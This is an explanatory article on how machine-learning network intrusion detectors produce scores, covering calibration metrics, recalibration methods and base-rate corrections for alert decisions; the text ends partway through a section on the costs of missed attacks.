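# Uncertainty Estimates for Machine-Learning Intrusion Detectors: Calibration, Bayesian Approximations and the Need for Precise Probabilities

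## What an intrusion detector's score is

An intrusion detection system is software that monitors a computer or a network for signs of attack and raises an alert when it finds them. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an incident as any violation of a security policy, or imminent threat of one, so a worm, an outsider breaking into a server and an employee misusing an account all count.

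Many detectors now learn from recorded traffic instead of following hand-written rules, though this is more common in research than in practice. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, note that only a fraction of security teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s. A learned detector outputs a label, such as "benign" or the name of an attack, and a score, which is usually a number between 0 and 1. A program might block a connection that scores 0.97 and leave one that scores 0.55 for a person to check. Treating the score as a probability in this way is reasonable only if it behaves like one, which depends on how the detector computes it.

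### What a detector monitors, and how it decides

Data crosses a network in packets, small units that each carry addresses and some content. A flow is a summary of many packets. As Goldschmidt and Chudá describe it, software groups packets that have the same source address, destination address, source port, destination port and protocol, then writes one record for each group with its start time, duration, packet count and byte count. Like a line on a telephone bill, the record shows who communicated and for how long, but not what they said. Encryption hides the content of packets but leaves the flow record usable, which is one reason so much research uses flows.

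Other detectors run on a single machine and read its logs. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of these host-based systems, describes audit records of processes starting other processes, reading and writing files, and opening network connections. NIST advises most organisations to combine network and host monitoring because each catches events that the other misses.

The oldest way to identify an attack is by its signature, which NIST's glossary defines as a "recognizable, distinguishing pattern associated with an attack", such as a particular string of bytes in a virus. Snort and Suricata, two widely used programs, compare traffic with long lists of these patterns. They are accurate on known attacks but have no pattern for an attack if nobody has written a rule for it.

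An anomaly detector builds a model of normal traffic and flags whatever departs from it, so it can in principle catch new attacks. It also raises false alarms, because plenty of harmless activity is rare too. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, adds that if an attacker is already active during training, the model learns the attack as part of normal traffic.

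A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples and assigns one of those labels to each new flow. Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification*, group supervised classifiers under signature-based detection. The grouping makes sense even though the method uses no written signatures, because a classifier can only choose among the classes in its training data. It can still recognise variants that an exact rule would miss. Supervised classifiers also produce the scores that look most like probabilities. An anomaly score is often just a distance from normal with no upper limit, so a value such as 14.2 is unlikely to be mistaken for a probability.

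### One flow, from features to alert

Suppose a workstation sends 4,000 small packets to a web server within two seconds. The monitoring software turns the exchange into a flow record, and the record into a list of numbers called features, such as duration, packet count and average packet size. The widely used CIC-IDS2017 dataset has 78 features. Campos removed features based on network addresses, among others, because a model can otherwise learn which machine the attacker used in the recording and little about attacks.

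From the features, a neural network computes one raw number for each class. These raw outputs are the logits. They can be negative, they have no fixed scale, and only the differences between them matter for what follows. The softmax function turns them into scores. If $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, the score for class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

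Suppose a detector has three classes: benign traffic, denial of service (flooding a machine until it can no longer serve its users) and port scan (probing a machine to find which services it runs). Suppose also that its logits for the example flow are 1, 3 and 0, in that order.

| Class | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.114 |
| Denial of service | 3.0 | 20.086 | 0.844 |
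| Port scan | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.042 |
| Sum | | 23.804 | 1.000 |

The label is the class with the highest score, here denial of service at 0.844. An operator who only wants to know whether the flow is an attack can add the two attack scores to get 0.886. The flow triggers an alert if the chosen score reaches a threshold that the operator sets. Either score would trigger an alert at a threshold of 0.8, but neither would at 0.9. Random forests, like neural networks, produce scores between 0 and 1, which they calculate by averaging the outputs of many decision trees.

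Moran (2026), in *Risk-Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models*, cites surveys in which a typical company's detectors raise 10,000 or more alerts a day, over half of them false. Analysts ignore some alerts, pass others to colleagues and switch off the rules that annoy them most. If the software sorts alerts by score, the score helps determine which ones anybody reads. A signature alert identifies the rule that fired. Heinzl and Nissl observe that learned host-based detectors instead produce a statistical score with no derivation to explain it.

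### Why the scores always sum to one

The softmax formula divides each exponential by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results sum to one for every input, whether it is a flow like thousands in the training data, a new attack, or a record that a faulty sensor filled with random values. Softmax divides this total among the listed classes and leaves no share for "none of these".

Subtracting 10 from each logit in the example gives −9, −7 and −10 but leaves the softmax scores unchanged, because the common factor of e^−10 cancels. If uniformly low logits indicated that the flow resembled none of the classes, the scores would not reflect it.

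Doubling the logits instead, to 2, 6 and 0, raises the score for denial of service from 0.84 to 0.98. In a linear classifier without constant terms, doubling every feature doubles the logits. A flow more extreme than anything in the training data can therefore score higher than a typical attack.

Strange traffic need not get a high score. Its logits may be nearly equal, in which case each of the three classes gets about a third. But the formula does not prevent a high score, and experiments are needed to measure how often one occurs. Talpini and colleagues warn that people often misread softmax outputs as the model's confidence, and cite several earlier studies in which models gave very high scores both to inputs they misclassified and to inputs from classes absent from training.

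### Counting hits and false alarms

Researchers usually judge a detector by the labels it assigns. An attack that raises an alert is a true positive, a benign flow that raises one is a false positive, and a missed attack is a false negative. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign flows that it flags.

In a hypothetical test with 100 attack flows and 1,000 benign ones, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 flags 90 of the attacks and 50 of the benign flows, so its detection rate is 0.90 and its false-positive rate is 0.05. If the operator raises the threshold to 0.9, the detector flags 60 attacks and 5 benign flows, and the rates fall to 0.60 and 0.005. The operator has accepted more missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms, without changing the model.

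The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off for every possible threshold, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign flow, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and ranking every attack above every benign flow gives 1.

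The area under the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Dividing every score by ten turns 0.9 into 0.09 but doesn't change the curve. A detector can therefore have an excellent ROC curve even if its scores are useless as probabilities. The curve doesn't measure calibration, which is whether, for example, nine in ten flows that score 0.9 are attacks.

Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to real attacks. In the example, it is 90 out of 140 at the lower threshold and 60 out of 65 at the higher one. It depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is how common attacks are in the traffic. The F1 score, often reported as the main result, is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

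### Traffic unlike the training data

All of these measures describe a particular test set, and they carry over to a working network only if the traffic there is similar. Goldschmidt and Chudá state the usual assumption that examples are independent of one another and that future data come from the same distribution as the training data. Network traffic constantly violates this assumption because people install new devices and applications, every organisation's traffic has its own patterns, and attackers deliberately change their methods. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it processes in use.

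An unseen attack, one whose type is absent from the training data, is an especially difficult case of distribution shift. Ordinary supervised detectors perform closed-set classification, which assigns every input to one of the training classes, so they have no correct specific label for an unseen attack. They can label it as a different attack, which still raises an alert, or as benign, which is worse because it raises none.

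Experiments on these problems repeatedly use a handful of public datasets. Goldschmidt and Chudá's survey classifies the four below as emulated. Real packets crossed a physical or virtual network, but scripts and attack tools generated them for the recording.

NSL-KDD is a cleaned version of a 1999 dataset derived from a 1998 simulation of an Air Force network. The University of New Brunswick (UNB) removed the many duplicate records and concedes that the result may not represent real networks perfectly.

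The University of New South Wales produced the UNSW-NB15 dataset in 2015 with a commercial traffic generator called IXIA PerfectStorm. The dataset contains about 2.5 million records and nine types of attack.

CIC-IDS2017 covers five working days on a small test network with 14 types of attack. According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page, most of the eleven earlier datasets the institute evaluated were out of date and unreliable. Users have since found wrong labels and badly assembled flows in CIC-IDS2017 too, and other researchers have released a corrected version.

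ToN-IoT, also from UNSW, comes from a testbed of virtual machines and internet-connected devices, and combines network traffic with sensor readings and operating-system data.

Labelling is easy on a test network because the experimenters know when they launched each attack, but test networks are simpler than real ones. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025), which studies the first three datasets, notes that attacks make up a larger share of those datasets than of real traffic. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) finds limited attack diversity in most benchmarks, and Goldschmidt and Chudá cite an estimate that public datasets cover only a third of known attacks.

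How researchers split a dataset into training and test sets matters as much as where the data came from. One attack can generate thousands of nearly identical flows, and a random split puts some of them in each set. Using a random split of CIC-IDS2017, Campos found that the best classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.997 at telling attacks from benign traffic. The best score fell to 0.596 when Campos held out whole attack campaigns, or whole recording days where the data did not identify the campaigns. Errors in the dataset explain a good part of the drop, because the best score under the same strict test was 0.949 on the corrected version.

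*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a worse result. Its tree-based classifier was trained on the Monday-to-Thursday traffic of CIC-IDS2017 and tested on Friday's, which contains kinds of attack that do not occur earlier in the week. The classifier detected 18% of the flows in a distributed denial-of-service attack, 0.1% of the port scans and none of the 329 flows from infected machines under remote control. Its false-positive rate rounded to zero.

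Detectors can perform poorly even without new attacks. Campos also trained classifiers on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on its 2018 successor, whose makers used largely the same attack tools on a different network. A random forest detected 68% of the attack flows. XGBoost, another tree-based method, detected 24%, although 99.6% of its alerts were correct.

Detection rates count the misses and leave out the scores that came with them. A port scan that the detector labels benign at 0.55 might still reach an analyst, if someone has arranged for doubtful cases to go to a person. At 0.99 it will not. A user who has only the score to go on may want to ask three things about it:

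- How often are labels with this score right?
- Did the training data contain anything like this flow?
- What should be done about it?

A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to another. The scores may match the observed frequencies on familiar traffic but be meaningless for Friday's port scans. Even a trustworthy score of 0.3 does not settle what to do, since it may justify cutting off a connection to a payment server but hardly justifies inspecting a printer.

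## Calibration: when a score can be read as a probability

How often labels with a given score turn out to be right is a matter of calibration. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the label the detector chooses, $\hat{P}$ for the score of that label (its confidence) and $Y$ for the true class. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

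Researchers call this top-label calibration, because it covers only the class with the highest score. Class-wise calibration applies the same test to every class $k$, including the classes the detector did not choose:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid p_k = p) = p \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } p$$

The example flow in the previous section scored 0.844 for denial of service and 0.042 for port scan. Top-label calibration requires that 84.4% of labels predicted with a confidence of 0.844 are correct. Class-wise calibration also requires that 4.2% of flows with a port-scan score of 0.042 are port scans. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration more strictly, requiring all of the scores to match the class frequencies at once, but measure the top-label form because it is more practical.

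A detector can pass the top-label test even when its confidence is wrong for each class. Suppose a two-class detector gives 1,000 flows a confidence of 0.9. It labels 800 as benign, 760 of them correctly, and 200 as attacks, 140 of them correctly. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 labels are correct, so top-label calibration holds exactly for these flows. Yet the benign labels are right 95% of the time and the attack labels only 70%. Flach describes this pattern in a tutorial on calibration, where a classifier is overconfident for one class and underconfident for the other.

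### Accuracy, ranking and single cases

On a network where 2% of flows are attacks, a detector that ignores its input and gives every flow an attack score of 0.02 is perfectly calibrated, in both the top-label and the class-wise sense, because exactly 2% of the flows with that score are attacks. But it labels every flow benign, so it catches no attacks, and its area under the ROC curve is 0.5, the same as guessing. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses this constant classifier to separate calibration from accuracy, and Huang, Park and Simeone (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Learning via Regularization, Confidence Minimization, and Selective Inference*, give a version with equally common classes.

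Conversely, a detector can classify perfectly and still be badly calibrated. A detector that gives every attack a score of 0.6 and every benign flow 0.4 ranks every attack above every benign flow and labels everything correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but its confidence is always 0.6 when its accuracy is 1.

Calibration is also a property of groups. A single flow with an attack score of 0.9 either is an attack or is not, and no frequency can determine which. The constant detector may give the same flow a score of 0.02, and both detectors can be perfectly calibrated, because the constant detector groups the flow with all traffic while the other groups it with flows that share particular features. An analyst would prefer the detector that uses those features, but for reasons other than calibration.

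### Measuring the gap

Few flows share exactly the same score, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. For each bin $B_m$ they compute the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$, and the mean confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$. With $n$ flows in total, the expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of flows in each bin, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap:

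$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big| \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_m \big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is a made-up test of a two-class detector on 1,000 flows. The detector's confidence in its chosen label cannot fall below 0.5, so five bins are enough.

| Confidence | Flows | Correct labels | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
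|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 20 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 40 | 22 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 120 | 84 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 800 | 776 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.037. The MCE is 0.20 and comes from a bin of only 40 flows.

A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. All five points here fall below it, so the detector is overconfident. Points the same distance above it would mean the detector is underconfident but would give the same ECE, which ignores the sign of the gap, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin contains,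 so the point for 40 flows looks as important as the point for 800.

The Brier score needs no bins. For each flow it adds up the squared differences between the scores and the truth, where $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and then averages over flows:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

The example flow with scores of 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042 contributes 0.039 if it is a denial-of-service attack and 1.499 if it is benign. Lower is better, and the worst possible value is 2.

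The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell classes apart, so a perfectly calibrated detector does not necessarily score zero. The constant detector from the 2% network scores 0.039, which looks excellent but reflects only how rare attacks are. The detector that separates the classes perfectly with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 gets 0.32, about eight times worse, although a simple correction of its scores would make it perfect. A Brier score is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate and a constant detector's score for comparison.

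### How a bad attack class stays hidden

Benign traffic usually dominates a test set, and a detector gives most of it a confidence near 1. For example, a detector might label 9,900 of 10,000 flows benign with a confidence of 0.99 and be right about 99% of them. If it labels the other 100 as attacks with a confidence of 0.95 and only 45 of them are attacks, an analyst who treats each alert as 95% certain will be wrong about most of them.

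The ECE for this test is 0.005. With bins of width 0.1, all 10,000 flows land in the top bin, so the MCE is also 0.005. The class-wise version misses the problem too, because it still divides by all 10,000 flows, so the attack class's gap of 0.50 on 1% of the traffic comes to only 0.005. The problem is visible only in the gap for the 100 alerts alone.

Bins with equal numbers of flows help somewhat. The review *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) prefers them to bins of equal width. With fifteen such bins, the lowest bin contains the 100 alerts and about 567 benign labels, and the MCE rises to 0.075 while the ECE stays at 0.005.

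Errors can also cancel inside a bin. The detector that gave every label a confidence of 0.9, but was right on 95% of its benign labels and 70% of its attack labels, has a top-label ECE of zero.

Minderer and colleagues explain that grouping scores into bins biases the ECE downward, while having few cases per bin biases it upward, especially for less accurate models. In one of their comparisons, changing the number of bins reversed the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration. The rarest class in the UNSW-NB15 test file, worms, has 44 flows, or about three per bin if there are fifteen bins. The accuracy in a typical bin can then only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated detector would show large gaps between confidence and accuracy. An ECE for such a rare class is therefore weak evidence about calibration, whether it is high or low.

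### Three ways to correct the scores

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression correct a trained detector's output without changing the detector. A researcher runs the detector on labelled flows that were not used in training, fits the correction to the resulting scores and true labels, and then measures calibration on a third set. In *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, for example, Alalawi (2026) uses 60% of each training file for training, 20% for fitting the correction and 20% for testing. The procedure assumes that all three sets come from the same distribution.

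**Temperature scaling** divides every logit by one positive number $T$ before the softmax step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The researcher chooses $T$ by trying different values and keeping the one with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the calibration set. The negative log-likelihood is the average of $-\log$ of the true class's score, so confident mistakes raise it sharply. Values of $T$ above 1 bring the scores closer together, and *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that neural networks typically need such a value because they are commonly overconfident. With $T = 2$, the example flow's scores change from 0.114, 0.844 and 0.042 to 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14.

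Dividing the logits by $T$ never changes which class scores highest, so it cannot change a label. With three or more classes, though, it can change the order of flows in an alert queue. At $T = 1$, a flow with logits of 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 0.79, and a flow with logits of 1.2, 0 and −10 has a confidence of 0.77. At $T = 2$, the confidences become 0.58 and 0.64, and the second flow moves ahead.

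A single value of $T$ can only correct overconfidence or underconfidence on average. It does not help the detector whose attack labels were right 70% of the time at a confidence of 0.9, because its average confidence was already correct and the best $T$ is 1.

**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a slope $a$ and a shift $b$. For a two-class detector with logit $z$ for "attack", the corrected probability is

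$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

The researcher again chooses the values with the lowest negative log-likelihood on the calibration set. The shift can raise or lower all the attack scores together. With $a = 0.86$ and $b = -1.05$, an attack score of 0.9 becomes 0.70 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.05, which are the observed frequencies in that example.

As long as $a$ is positive, the order of flows in a two-class problem stays the same, but their labels can change. Under the same correction, an attack score of 0.6 drops to 0.33, so a flow with that score no longer raises an alert at a threshold of 0.5. For several classes, the usual approach is to fit a separate curve for each class against all the others and rescale the results to sum to one, which can also change the order of the classes.

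**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the probability of an attack never falls as the score rises. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. Suppose the set has five flows with attack scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second, fourth and fifth are attacks. The attack at 0.4 and the benign flow at 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the method assigns both the average of their labels (1 for an attack, 0 for a benign flow). The fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

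The merged flows are now tied. In a two-class problem isotonic regression never reverses the order of two flows, but it can tie them, which sometimes lowers the area under the ROC curve. With several classes it can change the predicted labels in the same way as Platt scaling. The small example also shows that the method can rely on too little data, since any later flow that scores 0.9 gets a probability of 1 on the evidence of two attacks. Kull, Filho and Flach (2017) warn in *Beta calibration* that isotonic regression is prone to overfitting on smaller datasets.

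Calibration methods that fit more parameters need more labelled data. Temperature scaling fits one parameter regardless of the number of classes, and Platt scaling fits two per class. Isotonic regression fits a step function whose number of steps can grow with the data. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues calibrated a network that classified photographs of 200 bird species, using 2,897 images, or about 14 per species. Temperature scaling reduced the network's ECE from 9.2% to 1.9%, and isotonic regression reduced it to 5.2%. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling that lets every class's logit affect every other class, had more than 40,000 parameters to fit and raised the ECE to 21.1%. A rare attack likewise has few labelled examples, even when the full calibration set contains millions of flows.

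### From support vector machines to image networks

Platt (1999) developed the sigmoid correction for support vector machines, classifiers that output a position relative to the boundary between two classes rather than a probability. The method fits the sigmoid after the classifier is trained. It replaces the target labels of 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values. If the calibration set contains ten attacks, for example, each gets a target of 11/12. *Probability Calibration Trees* traces this adjustment to Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels.

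Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared the main learning methods of the time. In a poster of the same title, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2005) reported using 2,000 models on each of seven problems. Neural networks and bagged decision trees, which average many trees trained on random samples of the data, gave the best-calibrated probabilities. Boosted trees and support vector machines pushed probabilities away from 0 and 1. Naive Bayes classifiers pushed them toward 0 and 1 because they treat all features as independent. In network traffic, byte counts and packet counts rise together, so a naive Bayes detector would count much the same evidence twice. After Platt scaling or isotonic regression, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities of the methods compared.

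Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues found that neural networks were no longer well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories, a five-layer network of a 1998 design misclassified 45% of the test images and had an ECE of 4.9%. A 110-layer network misclassified 28% but had an ECE of 16.5%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.3%.

They linked the problem to deeper and wider networks, to batch normalisation (a technique that keeps values inside the network in a steady range during training) and to weaker penalties on large weights. They argue that a large network eventually gets almost all its training examples right, and can then reduce the training loss only by raising its confidence. Late in one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the negative log-likelihood on the same images got worse because the network's probabilities had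 become less accurate.

This study's experiments all used images or text, such as house numbers, news articles and film reviews. None used network traffic, although security papers sometimes cite the study as if it were about intrusion detection.

The finding also did not hold for every later network. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use the convolutions (small filters that slide across an image) of earlier designs. Their calibration advantage remained after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated on familiar images, but size could not account for the differences between families.

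The amount of training data did not explain them either. One convolutional model had an ECE of about 0.018 after temperature scaling whether its initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues conclude that architecture is probably a major factor, but they only speculate about the specific role of convolutions. Neither study shows whether a given intrusion detector is overconfident. Many detectors are ensembles of trees that use a few dozen flow features, which makes them very different from these image models.

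### Detectors tested on familiar traffic

*Classifier Calibration* (2021), an early attempt to calibrate security alerts, used the severity level, from 0 to 5, that an intrusion detection system's rules had assigned to each alert. The levels barely separated intrusions from normal behaviour, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.53. Recalibrating any score this weak gives a probability close to the base rate at every level, which may be well calibrated but does not help anyone choose which alert to open.

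Recent learned detectors do much better on traffic that resembles their training data. Alalawi measured top-label ECE with fifteen equally filled bins, averaged over three random splits, before applying any correction:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.011 |

By these figures, the scores need almost no correction. The boosted trees of 2005 needed correction, but XGBoost, a modern form of them, has the lowest error in both rows.

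These results are a weaker endorsement than they seem. If a detector is right 99% of the time and overconfident in every bin, its ECE cannot exceed 1%, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Detectors make few mistakes on random splits of the older benchmarks, so they have little room to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues noticed the same effect on a dataset of house numbers, where the network's ECE was 0.44% and its error rate was 1.98%. Relative to the number of mistakes, that network was about as badly calibrated as the others.

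XGBoost can also be poorly calibrated on ordinary traffic. In *A Federated Approach to Enhance Calibration of Distributed ML-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Talpini, Civiero and colleagues (2025) divided a version of ToN-IoT among ten simulated clients. The dataset contained about 17 million flows, covering benign traffic and nine kinds of attack. They used federated learning, in which each client trained trees on its own data and a central server combined the trees into one model without seeing the data. The combined model was highly miscalibrated whether the attacks were spread evenly or unevenly among the clients. The contrast with Alalawi's results suggests that calibration depends on the training procedure as well as the algorithm, although the two studies also used different datasets.

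Platt scaling reduced the error considerably. It worked best when the server had calibration data from all the clients, and almost as well when the clients fitted the curves together and shared only the fitted numbers. It worked less well when each client fitted its own curves, especially if different clients had seen different attacks. Accuracy and F1 scores hardly changed, except for some loss when each client fitted its own. But under every version, the error remained much higher for rare classes than for common ones. The rare classes included ransomware and man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an attacker secretly relays traffic between two machines.

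In *Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation for Trustworthy Deep IoT Attack Detection*, Pal, Islam and Liew (2025) describe deep-learning detectors as inherently overconfident, both on familiar traffic and after a distribution shift. They built a small network that can run on devices with little computing power, and a framework that adds calibration and uncertainty estimates to it or to other deep detectors. On IoT-23, a large benchmark of traffic from internet-connected devices, they report that their approach outperforms existing ones in both calibration and detection. This is evidence that deep detectors benefit from correction on this kind of traffic. But "inherently" is too strong for deep networks in general, because Minderer and colleagues found image models that were well calibrated.

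Other detectors now have built-in calibration. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) estimates the probability of an incident from sudden changes in a stream of traffic, and the curves in its reliability diagrams for UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017 lie close to the diagonal. However, a reliability diagram can look good even when the probabilities for a few hundred alerts are badly wrong.

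*A Calibrated and Explainable Bimodal Machine Learning Framework for Hybrid Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies isotonic regression to random forests and reports that recall for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in web pages, rose from 0.40 to 0.64. The gain came from lowering that attack's alert threshold to 0.30. Lowering the threshold on an uncalibrated score would also have caught more attacks and raised more false alarms. Calibration makes the threshold easier to interpret, because three in ten alerts with a score of exactly 0.30 should be real attacks.

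## From a probability to a decision: base rates, costs and abstention

A calibrated score of 0.30 means that three in ten events with that score are attacks, but only if attacks are as common on the live network as in the calibration data. They are usually much rarer on the live network.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what this rarity does to alerts. The longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes an imaginary site with a few tens of workstations that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, give a base rate of 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. Write $I$ for an intrusion and $A$ for an alert. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alert is real:

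$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}$$

Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.001 examines a million flows, 20 of which are malicious. On average, it catches 19.8 of the malicious flows and raises about 1,000 false alerts. Although it labels 99.9% of flows correctly, the chance that an alert is real is 19.8 in 1,020, or about 2%.

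A perfect detection rate would raise the share of alarms that are real from 1.94% to only 1.96%, whereas a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would raise it to 66%. Axelsson therefore calls the false-alarm rate the limiting factor. Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. At this base rate, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

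The base rate in this argument is a guess, and Axelsson calls it subjective. The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as one case. If ten records make one event, the same site has 100,000 events a day, and a false-positive rate of 0.001 produces 100 false alarms instead of 1,000, although 2% of alerts are still real. *On Preempting Advanced Persistent Threats Using Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Cao, 2019) gives a measured figure. During a staged attack on a large computing centre, 15 of the day's 97,327 security events belonged to the attack. At that base rate, 13% of the alerts from the detector in the example would be real. The percentage would be lower on most days, when no attack is staged. *BARS* (2026) still names false alarms as the main constraint on using machine-learning detectors in practice.

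The base-rate fallacy is to read a detection rate of 0.99, or a score of 0.99 based on a dataset full of attacks, as the probability that a given alert is real. Scores calibrated on live traffic avoid this problem because they already account for the base rate.

### Moving a score to a new base rate

The correction is easiest to derive with odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. For a flow with features $x$ and a base rate $b$, Bayes' theorem becomes

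$$\frac{P(\text{attack} \mid x)}{P(\text{benign} \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{attack})}{P(x \mid \text{benign})} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical these features are of attacks than of benign traffic. It does not contain the base rate. If the base rate changes from $b$ to $b'$ and the likelihood ratio does not change, dividing by the old base-rate odds and multiplying by the new ones turns the old score $p$ into the corrected score $p'$:

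$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved an equivalent formula. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, so that the old base-rate odds are 1, gives a flow a score of 0.99, or odds of 99. On a network where 2 flows in 100,000 are malicious, the corrected odds are 99 × 0.00002 = 0.00198, a probability of about 0.2%. A flow would need an original score of 0.99998 to have an even chance of being an attack.

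Near 1, tiny errors in the original score become large ones after correction. A score of 0.999 corrects to about 2%, ten times the result for 0.99. The 0.009 gap between the scores hardly affects an ECE, but a detector that outputs one in place of the other misstates the live risk by a factor of ten.

For a two-class detector, the correction subtracts 10.8 from the logit. This is Platt scaling with a slope of 1, except that the shift is calculated from the two base rates instead of fitted to labelled flows.

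The formula assumes that only the proportions of attacks and benign flows have changed since training, and that the traffic within each class still looks the same. This assumption fails if new backup software starts sending huge nightly transfers, or if attackers switch from floods to slow scans. The formula then still produces a probability, with no sign that it is wrong. The formula also requires the new base rate, which few operators know.

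Researchers often change the base rate of the training data because a model trained on few attacks may fail to detect them. Oversampling duplicates attack examples, undersampling deletes benign ones, and class weights make each mistake on an attack count more in training. All three raise the model's attack scores. If a model can fit the weighted data well, a weight of $w$ on attacks multiplies the predicted odds of an attack by $w$. With a weight of 99, a flow whose true probability of being an attack is 0.10 gets a score of 0.92. Dividing the odds by 99 recovers the 0.10, provided that the rebalancing did not change the mix of traffic within each class, as it would if only the easy benign flows were deleted instead of a random sample.

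### What a miss costs

Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed attack costs $r$ units. For a flow with attack probability $p$, raising an alert has an expected cost of $1-p$ and ignoring the flow has an expected cost of $rp$. An alert is the cheaper choice when $1-p < rp$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

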